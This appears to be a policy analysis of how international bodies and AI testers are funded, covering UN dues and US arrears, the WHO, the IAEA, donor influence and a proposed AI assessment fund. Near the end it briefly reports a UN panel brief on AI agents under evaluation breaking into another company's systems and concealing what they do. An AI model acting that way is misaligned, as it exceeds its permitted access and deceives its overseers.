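This changes the five-state game. Suppose the large state hosts the leading developers, and each $10 million of testing costs it $5 million through delayed releases and leaked secrets. The first $10 million of testing is now worth only $9 million to it, so it pays nothing, and neither do the other states. An agreement could still help. The five states would do best with a budget of $20 million, and all of them would gain if the large state paid $8 million and each small state paid $3 million.

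The host might lose less than this if its rivals accepted the same tests, and it also has reason to fear accidents at home. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might contribute to safety while acting independently, for example by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests. The United States does something similar when it pays for its own testing centre and rejects international authority over AI. The centre can keep its results private, so other countries cannot count on the benefit that free-riders get in the example.

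If testing cost the host more than $14 million for the first $10 million spent, the host would lose even if the other four paid for everything. It would then have a reason to keep the body away from its developers' models, and the small states could not make up for that by paying more.

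## Are assessed contributions more reliable than voluntary ones?

Membership dues should avoid many of these problems, because a state that joins an organisation accepts a legal duty to pay them. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes dues as a regular source of income for staff and core programmes, while voluntary contributions may fluctuate from year to year. For most governments, dues are slightly more reliable. By the end of 2025, UN members other than the United States had paid at least 97% of that year's dues to the regular budget. Donors other than the United States have paid, or could still pay on time, 93% of their pledges to the health and climate funds. But the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion in September 2026, and the UN had almost no means of making it pay.

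### How the UN divides its bill

The UN General Assembly sets each member's share of the regular budget for three years at a time. Its current scale, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027 and follows the principle that states should pay broadly what they can afford.

The formula starts with gross national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods so that one good or bad year does not change the bill much. It then makes two deductions for poorer countries. One allows for their debts. The other applies to any country whose income per head is below the average for all members, and cuts its share by 80% of the percentage gap. A country with half the average income is 50% below it, so its share falls by 40%. Richer members make up the difference.

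The Assembly also sets a minimum share of 0.001% of the budget and a maximum of 22%, or 0.01% for the least developed countries. Only the United States reaches the 22% maximum, and the other members cover the rest of what the formula would have charged it.

| Member | Share | Dues for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 759.1 |
| China | 20.004% | 690.2 |
| Japan | 6.930% | 239.1 |
| Germany | 5.692% | 196.4 |
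| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 137.7 |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.35 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | 0.03 |

*$ million. Each share is multiplied by the approved budget of $3.45 billion; actual bills also reflect credits and other adjustments.*

Three states owe just under half of the budget, while 28 owe the minimum of about $34,500 each. The cap for the least developed countries greatly lowers Bangladesh's share, which is the same as Albania's even though Bangladesh has a far larger population.

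Peacekeeping has a separate budget. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of it than of the regular budget, to cover discounts for poorer states. This raises the American share to 26.15% and China's to 23.78%, while Japan's stays at 6.93%.

### What the United States owes

The $4.26 billion figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing updated on 27 October. It cites UN figures that put American arrears on 30 September 2026 at $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The regular-budget debt equals about 21 months of American dues. When the UN gave a similar total in May, the US government said the actual figure was much lower, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

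The September total already accounts for a large payment. In August the State Department told Congress that it would transfer $725 million to the regular budget. It also planned to pay $125 million for peacekeeping operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the Associated Press' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). In September it paid the $725 million in full and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

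| American arrears | May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Peacekeeping | 2.2 | 2.95 |
| Both | 4.2 | 4.26 |

*$ billion, leaving out $44 million that the United States owed to UN tribunals in May.*

The United States paid $827 million but still owed at least as much afterwards as it had in May. Its peacekeeping debt grew by more than its regular-budget debt shrank, probably because the UN had sent out bills for the peacekeeping year that began in July.

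Some of the peacekeeping debt results from American law. In 1994 Congress capped the US contribution at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, below what the UN charges. The gap is now 1.15 percentage points, or about $62 million of the $5.4 billion budget for 2025–26. It has been wider, and the unpaid amounts have accumulated. But the cap cannot explain most of the recent shortfall. In October 2025 the United States agreed to pay only $682 million of the $1.4 billion it owed for peacekeeping that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All of Its UN Peacekeeping* (2025). In response, the UN planned to cut a quarter of its peacekeeping troops and staff.

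The United States has also been choosing what to pay for. The UN bills members separately for nearly every peacekeeping mission, so a government can pay for only the missions it likes. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, calls this an "à la carte approach" in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025). Washington has also withheld about $153 million on policy grounds, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. Paying selectively in effect earmarks a state's dues, although the General Assembly's resolution on the scale of assessments urges members to pay "without imposing conditions".

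### Running out of cash

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and the UN cut about 2,900 posts to stay within it, according to IISD, a think tank that covers UN negotiations. The smaller budget reduced what members owed, but members could still fail to pay.

By 1 December 2025 the UN had not received $877 million of that year's dues. It had therefore collected about 76% of its regular budget, almost the same as the Global Fund's 75% conversion rate for its 2022 round. The rates are similar because of the same donor, the United States. The UN ended the year with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues from 2025 and earlier years, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). UN officials attribute about 95% of the regular-budget debt to the United States. All other member states together therefore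 owed roughly $80 million, which is less than 3% of their $2.9 billion in dues for 2025, even if all of that debt dated from 2025.

Even reliable members often pay late. The UN expects payment within 30 days of sending its bills, but only 51 of 193 members paid on time in 2026, according to Ellmers in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*. By 18 August, 129 had paid in full. China was not yet among them, but it had settled its regular dues by early October. In 2024 it paid on 27 December, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN80 Solvency Imperative*. Paying that late still gives a 100% conversion rate for the year, but the money arrives too late to cover November salaries.

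In autumn 2025 the UN filled the gap by borrowing from its own accounts. It took $250 million from its working capital fund to cover September's payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by the financial controller Jose Navarro. It still nearly ran out of money that December. The UN had faced such shortages before. 2022 was the only year covered by a United Nations briefing (2025) in which the organisation avoided special measures to save cash.

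On 1 July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget would have no cash beyond August unless more dues came in, as reported in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The American payment arrived in September. Ronny Patz, an expert on UN finance, had predicted that a payment of that size would get the organisation through the year but leave it with no reserves. In October India's delegate still described the cash balance as low and put unpaid regular dues at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier.

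The UN AI Panel has no dues of its own, but its secretariat depends on existing UN staff. A hiring freeze caused by unpaid American dues could therefore slow the Panel's work even if no government had decided to cut that work.

### Returning money that never arrived

Until June 2026, a UN accounting rule made each shortfall worse. The UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget against its members' later bills, even for members in arrears. The rule was reasonable when the UN had spent less than it received. But when members failed to pay, the UN had to spend less and then credit members with money it had never received.

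Suppose the UN has an annual budget of $100, one state owes 22% of it and never pays, and the others pay in full. The UN spends whatever cash it receives.

| Year | Bills under the old rule | Cash received | Bills under the new rule | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 78 |
| 2 | 78 | 60.8 | 100 | 78 |
| 3 | 60.8 | 47.5 | 100 | 78 |

*Invented example in dollars. Credits reduce the next year's bills; in practice they take longer to appear.*

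In the first year, the UN collects $78 of its $100 budget and leaves the other $22 unspent. Under the old rule, it takes that $22 off the next year's bills, so it asks members for only $78 and receives 78% of that. By the third year, it receives less than half of its approved budget, although only one member has failed to pay.

The UN faced returning $1.5 billion in credits to member states in less than twelve months, according to its *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. That was enough to threaten the organisation. The General Assembly has now agreed, for a four-year trial, that the UN will return unspent money only when it has the cash, which cut the expected credits to about $320 million.

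The new rule stops the UN's income from shrinking year after year, but in the example the UN is still $22 short every year. Ramanathan compared the decision to plugging holes in a leaking boat so that it could reach the shore for repairs. In the controller's view, the repair is for all members to pay in full.

### A penalty that starts after two years

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. This is the only formal penalty for not paying. The Assembly can make an exception if the failure to pay is beyond the state's control. Russia, for example, has complained that sanctions obstruct bank transfers to the UN.

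A two-year limit on arrears is long for an organisation that has to pay its staff every month. A government can pay eleven months late every year, or permanently owe one full year's dues, without penalty. Even the governments that exceed the limit don't always respond to the threat by paying. Venezuela owes $38 million, more than 16 times its dues for 2025, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation.

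The United States is close to the limit. Two years of its dues come to roughly $4.4 billion ($1.6 billion for the regular budget and $2.8 billion for peacekeeping), though Chen's projections imply a limit of about $4.3 billion. American arrears were $4.26 billion in September, at or just below the limit, and further bills could take them past it by January 2027 unless Washington pays more.

Before the September payment, the United States owed about $5 billion, clearly above the Article 19 limit. The size of the payment is consistent with the United States paying just enough to protect its vote, but the administration gave no reason when Reuters asked. The administration had also been demanding UN reforms, and the UN's partial delivery of them may also explain the payment.

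Losing the vote might not matter much to a large power. Article 19 covers only the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council. Chen thinks this would suit an administration that wants the UN to concentrate on peace and security. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also considers the penalty more symbolic than practical, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome*. Small states have more to lose, because the Assembly is the main place where their votes count, but their dues hardly affect the budget.

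### The World Health Organization loses its largest donor

A state can also leave the organization. The World Health Organization (WHO) was trying to rely more on dues when the United States, its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw.

Dues had fallen to about 16% of the WHO's budget by 2020–21, and donors earmarked most of the rest. This left the organisation with money for the diseases that interested its donors but too little for its own priorities. In May 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in steps, by 2030–31 at the latest, to half of the 2022–23 base budget, which pays for regular programmes and excludes most emergency work. A 20% increase took effect for 2024–25, and in May 2025 members approved another 20% for 2026–27.

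That second increase is good evidence that governments will pay more in dues when they agree on the need, because many of them were cutting foreign aid at the time. But the later increases are still closer to pledges than to dues, because members have to approve each one in a new two-year budget. The target is also based on an old budget, so inflation will reduce what the money can buy.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. It had given the organisation about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, most of it voluntary, and the withdrawal ended both dues and voluntary payments. In May 2025 members had already cut the planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. That November the WHO expected to lose more than 2,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by mid-2026. The American withdrawal and cuts by other donors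 both contributed to these reductions.

A larger share of dues would not necessarily have reduced the damage to the WHO when the United States left. The United States had supplied somewhat less than a fifth of the WHO's total income. If all of that income had come from dues, with each member's share capped at 22%, the WHO would have depended on the United States slightly more. But dues would have let the WHO choose which programmes to protect. When money is earmarked, some programmes lose their funding at once while others keep money that managers cannot move.

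### Inspections on dues, security on gifts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a useful comparison because it funds two related kinds of work differently. It pays for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, mainly from assessed contributions. Safeguards take up more than a third of its regular budget. Most of its nuclear security work, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, is paid for by a voluntary fund created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

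The division reflects which costs members could agree to share. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, so the International Atomic Energy Agency needs inspectors for as long as the treaty lasts. Protecting nuclear sites is each government's responsibility, and some members have not wanted their dues to pay for it in other countries.

Dues also suit inspections because inspectors sometimes have to examine a government that would rather not be inspected, and that government cannot stop the work by cancelling a gift. It could refuse to pay its dues, but for most states that would be a small part of the budget. Donors have more say over nuclear security work, often attaching conditions to their money or choosing the countries and projects it supports. The agency also finds it harder to offer permanent jobs when it does not know what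 donors will give in a few years.

Even the IAEA's safeguards work depends partly on voluntary contributions, as when governments lend experts or pay for research into inspection methods. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the agency relied on voluntary contributions for much of the extra cost of monitoring Iran's compliance. Members had long kept its regular budget almost flat after inflation, so assessed contributions could not rise quickly to cover a large new task. The agency's nuclear security programme, which is funded voluntarily, grew from very little into a permanent part of its work. A body that tests AI models may face a similar choice between a steady budget for testing and a more flexible one for helping countries build their own capacity.

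### Stable bills and unpredictable payments

The amounts members are billed in dues are clearly more stable than the amounts donors pledge. The UN fixes each member's share for three years, and its approved budget fell by only 7% from 2025 to 2026, during its worst financial crisis in decades. For 2027, António Guterres has proposed a further cut of 1.2%, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Pledges to the Global Fund fell 20% between its 2022 and 2025 rounds.

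Actual payments are much less stable, because one state can withhold a fifth of them. Unpaid dues stay on the UN's books as a debt, which a later payment can reduce, as the $725 million did. By contrast, when the United States cancelled its pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which is voluntary, the fund dropped the money from its table of pledges. A recorded debt is valuable to an organisation that can wait for the money, but the UN had to cut posts and peacekeepers in the meantime.

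Whether assessed or voluntary contributions are more predictable depends on the timescale. A UN manager can estimate Japan's dues for next year to within a few per cent, which no manager of a voluntary fund can do for a donor that has not yet pledged. But once a voluntary donor has signed an agreement with payment dates, the fund may know better than the UN when its money will come. The UN can infer very little from its 30-day deadline about whether China will pay in February or December. In July 2026 Ramanathan was counting on receiving about 90% of the year's dues, but that depended largely on one decision in Washington.

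The timing of payments would matter a great deal to a testing laboratory, which may need to rent a lot of computing power at short notice when a company is about to release a new model. Reserves that cover a few months of spending would protect it from members that pay late, but not from a large member that pays nothing for two years.

### Who gets to decide

Dues should also make an institution more independent, because all members share the cost and no single payer chooses the projects. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) describes a shift from such collective support to "fragmented, conditional, and donor-driven" funding. The center's analysts, Thibault Camelli and Patz, want the next Secretary-General to refuse money whose conditions would stop the UN from carrying out agreed tasks.

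The disputes over the Human Rights Council and peacekeeping show that assessed dues cannot prevent a large payer from trying to steer an institution. But the payer has to do so by publicly withholding money it legally owes. A voluntary donor seeking the same influence only has to fund a different project, and the money it doesn't give is not recorded as arrears. The legal duty therefore makes influence more visible and somewhat harder to exert.

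Schaefer argues, reasonably, that large payers are not wrong to want more control, because many of the countries that vote on UN budgets have little "financial skin in the game". The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions. Under the current scale, the 129 members with the smallest shares could form that majority, although together they owe only about 1.7% of the regular budget.

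In practice, the Assembly usually seeks consensus rather than letting those states outvote the countries that pay. It adopted the 2026 budget without a vote, after nearly three months of negotiations. Seeking consensus gives large payers much more influence than their single votes suggest, and lets them hold budgets down. If an AI body copied this system, a government whose companies it tests could have a strong say over the size of the body's testing budget, though it could not choose which tests to cut.

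### What voluntary money does better

Voluntary contributions let donors start work that the full membership would not approve. The UN AI Panel's four donors, for example, could support it without the agreement of the 193 governments that had refused to give the UN's digital office any new posts. A few countries that want to test AI models can begin with their own money. A treaty with binding dues could take years to negotiate and might leave out the states that host the leading developers.

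A government that dislikes an institution but supports part of its work may also give voluntarily. The Trump administration promised $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief in 2026 while the United States was still behind on its dues, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. This is weak evidence for voluntary funding in general, because the same government has ended the vast majority of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies and programmes, as Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) reports. Ellmers considers many of the UN bodies that depend on voluntary contributions to be in an even worse position than the regular budget. Foundations and companies can replace some of the missing money, but they have their own interests.

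A better argument for voluntary funds is that many of them plan more cautiously. The Green Climate Fund approves a project only once it has the money, so it could keep approving projects after the American and British cuts. The UN approves a budget assuming that every member will pay, then cuts spending during the year when some do not. Institutions funded by dues could plan more cautiously too. Camelli and Patz recommend that the Secretary-General base future budget proposals on realistic assumptions about payment. For the UN in 2026, that would have meant planning for the possibility that the largest contributor would pay little of its dues before September.

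## What does private money add, and what influence does it buy?

Private donors supply a modest share of the money for international health funds, and the largest of them has lately been steadier than many governments. In climate finance, private investors have put in far less than governments predicted. AI testing depends on companies for more than money, because they own the models that testers need to examine. Donors and companies can therefore influence an institution without asking it to change a result. The best evidence on limiting that influence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

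### Steady gifts and missing investments

The Gates Foundation pledged $912 million to the Global Fund in both 2022 and 2025. Most of the large government donors cut their pledges in 2025, so the foundation's share of the total rose.

| Fund and period | Private donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2022 round | Gates Foundation | $912 million | 5.8% |
| Global Fund, 2025 round | Gates Foundation | $912 million | 7.2% |
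| Gavi, 2025 round | Gates Foundation | $1.6 billion | About 18% |
| Digital Cooperation Fund, to end of 2025 | Omidyar Network Fund | $750,000 | 8.7% |
| Digital Cooperation Fund, 2025 only | Omidyar Network Fund | $400,000 | 28% |

*Pledges for the health funds, payments for the Digital Cooperation Fund.*

Pledges are often broken because a parliament refuses the money or a government loses an election, and neither can happen to a foundation. A foundation can still change its plans, and the Gates Foundation intends to close by the end of 2045. The last two rows show how quickly a small donor can become important when most governments pay nothing.

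The Gates Foundation is also one of the WHO's largest contributors, and it restricts nearly all of what it gives to specific purposes. Between 2000 and 2024 it gave about $5.5 billion, more than half of it for polio, according to an analysis in the journal *BMJ Global Health*. The WHO's own members had resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio, but the WHO cannot move that money to diabetes or to a new outbreak. In some African countries, polio grants have long paid for a large part of the WHO's staff, including people who also track other diseases, so success against polio would leave a gap in the WHO's budget.

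Climate finance is a warning about another kind of private money: investment that governments count on to meet their own pledges. Rich countries had promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. In 2016 they projected that $67 billion of it would be public, which left about $33 billion to come from private investors. OECD figures later put the public part at about $68 billion in 2020 and the private part at $13 billion. Governments had delivered the public money they projected, so the shortfall in private money accounted for the whole gap. Private investment reached $22 billion in 2022, still well short of the $33 billion expected for 2020.

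Most of that climate money is invested by companies that hope to earn a return, for example from a solar farm. A laboratory that publishes safety tests offers investors no comparable return. Its private money would have to come as gifts or as fees from the companies it tests, and either could give the funder influence over the laboratory.

### How a gift changes an institution

A foundation can change what a testing laboratory studies without asking it to change any results. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million a year in core funding and a foundation adds $5 million for tests of one danger, such as AI models helping with cyberattacks. A third of the laboratory's budget then goes to that danger before its managers have decided anything. If the grant pays 7% for overheads and the real overheads are 15%, the laboratory must cover the difference, about $400,000, from its core funding. It hires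 specialists in cyberattacks, who naturally propose more work on cyberattacks. Managers who would rather study something else must then lay people off or ask the foundation to renew the grant.

Large donors often sit on the board. The Gates Foundation has a permanent seat at Gavi, alongside the WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank. The Global Fund's rules give private donors less power. Foundations share one of the board's 20 votes and companies share another, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority in both the donor group and the recipient group. Even one seat lets its holder see proposals early and object before they reach a vote.

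Companies can also get a seat without an obvious gift. In July 2026 the UN and its telecommunications agency were about to convene the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams, drawing on a report by Axios, listed the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic among the members. Benioff said the first meeting would cover AI infrastructure, uses such as health and education, and "ensuring trust and safety". The commission is separate from the UN AI Panel, and nothing suggests that it will test models, but it gives executives a place to argue for their own priorities under the UN's name.

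A donor may lend staff instead of money. Seconded experts usually expect to return to their old employer, so they may hesitate to write something it would dislike. The UN AI Panel guarded against this with its three drafters from the United Nations University. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), they answered to the Panel on the text's content and to the university only on administrative matters. The risk was already small because the university does not sell AI models. The same arrangement would be a less convincing safeguard for a drafter who came from an AI developer and hoped to return.

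Donors can shape results by paying for the measurements. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which began in 2007 with $105 million from the Gates Foundation, produces some of the most widely used estimates of how much harm each disease does. Donors, including the foundation, use such estimates to decide what to fund. The foundation has therefore funded both the estimates and some of the work they guide, though that doesn't make the estimates wrong.

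Medical research offers better evidence that sponsors matter at this stage. In a 2017 review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual checks on research methods did not explain the difference. The sponsors may have influenced the choice of comparison, the outcomes measured or the wording of the conclusions. An AI developer could similarly fund tests that its models are likely to pass.

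Companies can also influence an assessment without funding it. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN AI Panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Public money for the Panel would not solve this. Somebody would have to pay for independent measurements that the Panel could use instead.

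Self-censorship is the hardest form of influence to detect. A laboratory with a two-year grant might find something embarrassing to the donor in month 16, two months before it asks for a renewal. Its managers could publish at once or order another round of checks, which is nearly always defensible. If they wait until month 25, after the grant has ended, an investigator may find no instruction from the donor and no deleted passage.

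Insiders sometimes complain about donor influence. In a memo that became public in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of the WHO's malaria programme, warned that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle diversity of views among scientists. He thought researchers who depended on the same funder had become reluctant to criticise one another's work. This was one official's complaint during a dispute over who should set malaria policy, so it cannot show how common the problem was.

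### Does the money change priorities or findings?

David Stuckler and three colleagues compared the WHO's two main sources of money in *The Lancet* in 2008. They found that infectious diseases received roughly 60% of the dues in the 2006–07 budget and roughly 90% of the voluntary contributions. Voluntary donors, most of them governments, clearly preferred infectious diseases. The comparison probably overstates how far they moved the WHO's overall agenda, because members may have used dues to fill the gaps that donors left. If so, members would have spent more of the dues on infectious diseases without the voluntary money.

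Earmarking seems to reduce the quality of work too. Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg (2023) studied 7,571 projects from the World Bank and five other development organisations. Projects with earmarked money performed worse and were less cost-effective, which they attributed to the extra reporting and supervision that donors require. Most of the donors were governments, so this is a drawback of restrictions no matter who imposes them.

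Evidence about auditors is more mixed than advocates of independent AI testing sometimes suggest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that financial incentives systematically bias auditors towards findings that please managers. They cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

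But a 2002 study by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between auditors' consulting fees and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. The study covered more than 1,000 American companies in financial distress. The researchers suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and lost reputations more than they valued the fees. AI testers also have reputations to protect, but there is no comparable history of courts punishing careless tests of models, so the finding offers limited reassurance about AI testers.

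The Indian study is more useful because it was an experiment. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

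Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to do this, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The results, published in 2013, are strong evidence that the whole package worked, but they don't show how much the central pool contributed, because the auditors also knew that someone might check their readings. An AI fund that copied the pool without the repeat measurements could be less effective.

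### Who pays the testers of AI?

AI companies have begun to pool funding on a small scale. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund gives grants for research on safety and testing. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, which gave the companies less direct say over which projects received grants. The fund was about the size of one year's appropriation for America's CAISI.

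Many testers have no such distance, because a company hires them to examine its own model. These organisations are often small, and losing one contract could threaten their survival. Koivula and Tlaie add that individual testers recruited from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and that some may hope for a job at a company they are testing.

The proposed AI Assessment Fund would be a larger pool, to which each leading company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, so five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

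The proposal would remove the tester's most direct reason to please a particular client. However, a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, so under the proposed formula it could owe much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. Contributions would also be voluntary at first, so a company could leave after a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie accept that money is not enough and want assessors to have secure access to models and a protected way to report interference.

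Access to a model can matter more than a cash gift. A company that offers free access decides which version the tester sees and how many days the tester has with it before release. The company may also decide whether the tester can switch off the model's safeguards and what the tester may publish. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing cash removes one source of pressure, but the tester still needs the company's goodwill to get access before the next release.

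A tester can usually spend computing credits only with the company that issued them, and they expire. A laboratory that runs $3 million of tests a year on credits looks cheap, but it would need $3 million a year in cash to do the same work if the company stopped renewing them. If the donor also makes the models being tested, the laboratory may have to run its tests on that company's machines, and would need technical protection to keep the questions secret.

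McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes a similar argument about the proposed Global Fund for AI. If large technology companies supplied the fund's computing, models and training, poorer countries could gain access to AI but become more dependent on those companies. This is a prediction, and if the fund refused the gifts, countries with almost no computing power would have to wait for cash.

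A philanthropic donor can have a financial stake in AI companies too. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, and it said it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Paying for a test that delayed an OpenAI product could reduce the foundation's own wealth. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long given money to AI safety research and contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's fund. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

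It can be hard to tell what outcome a donor with such an interest would favor. An investor in one developer may gain from a harsh report on its rival, lose from strict rules for everyone, or gain from those rules if competitors find them harder to meet. Many of these donors bought their shares because they already cared about AI safety. Banning all such money would exclude some of the people most willing to fund testing, but readers couldn't judge the results if the rules ignored donors' investments.

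### The argument over the UN AI Panel

Tucker and colleagues raised these concerns about the UN AI Panel in July 2026. They objected to the missing details about its donors and the lack of declarations of members' interests in its report. They noted that the Panel warns about the concentration of AI power while relying on three rich governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth. "To be clear, this is not evidence of capture," they wrote, but they complained that the Panel asked the public to trust its members as scientists, whereas climate scientists had needed to earn trust by being open.

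They also thought the Panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk resembled the research interests of some prominent members. If they are right, the emphasis could come from the Panel's membership rather than from the donors.

The critics disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. It still published criticism of the Panel's dependence on Omidyar money. This is weak evidence against the crudest form of donor control, in which funders suppress criticism by their grantees, but it is little guide to how a scientific panel would behave.

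The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so afterwards. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. These are real protections, but disclosing interests to the UN does not make them public. Even if every member had declared everything, outsiders would have no means of checking.

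Governments also did not write detailed rules for handling the interests that the AI Panel's members declare. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that member states collectively set the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. But the AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the Panel's rules. Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

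Oweke used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, which wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel. Richer countries objected that this would endanger its independence. They had a point, since governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel is not under that pressure, but it also has no outside body that could have set rules for its leaders.

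UN agencies also have interests, and Oweke describes them as competing for a shrinking supply of donor money, sometimes by lobbying governments for stronger mandates. Governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the Panel's secretariat alone and preferred to draw on several agencies, but the office still coordinates the secretariat and raises money for it. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation between that office and the Panel's scientific work.

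The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British news outlet Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. If the UN did acknowledge conflicts of interest, as reported in the headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that would be significant, but it would not show that anybody had altered a finding. A member with a job or investment in the industry has a conflict of interest even if their work is impeccable.

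Kahl (2026) describes the UN's process more favourably in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary published in November. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before their nomination and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal, where a member steps aside from a discussion or decision. That could be consistent with the headline if the UN knew about the conflicts and thought it had managed them. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the UN can manage conflicts privately and still expect the public to rely on the result.

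One donor, the Omidyar Network, may have a direct interest. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* reports that the network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The outlet is conservative and was attacking a liberal donor, so its framing deserves caution. The disclosed investment is better established than the accusations around it, but it does not show how much the shares matter to the donor or whether anyone at the Panel considered them.

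The Panel's published work shows little sign of leniency towards companies. In September it released a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Criticism of OpenAI alone would not reassure a reader who suspects a bias towards its competitor Anthropic, but the warning about training methods applies well beyond OpenAI, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

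### Which safeguards would help?

Institutions commonly try to limit donors' influence by requiring a minimum number of donors or by capping each one's share. A minimum number achieves little alone, because a body with ten donors could still get 90% of its money from one of them. The Global Fund had 83 donors in its 2022 round, but the United States pledged 38% of the money.

A cap on each donor's share does more, but it can be expensive. Suppose a testing body accepts no more than 20% of its income from any donor. If four governments give $6 million each and a foundation offers $16 million, the body can take only $6 million from the foundation, which is 20% of the resulting $30 million. It has to turn down $10 million, a quarter of the $40 million offered. If one of the governments then leaves, the body cannot meet the cap at any budget, because with four donors, at least one must supply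 25% or more. If the cap were measured against a planned budget over several years, one withdrawal would not force the body to return other donors' money.

Caps also need to count related donors together. A developer, its foundation and one of its early investors could be listed as three donors, though all three might lose money if one of the developer's models did badly in a test. A separate limit on total contributions linked to AI companies would work better, provided the body asked donors about their investments.

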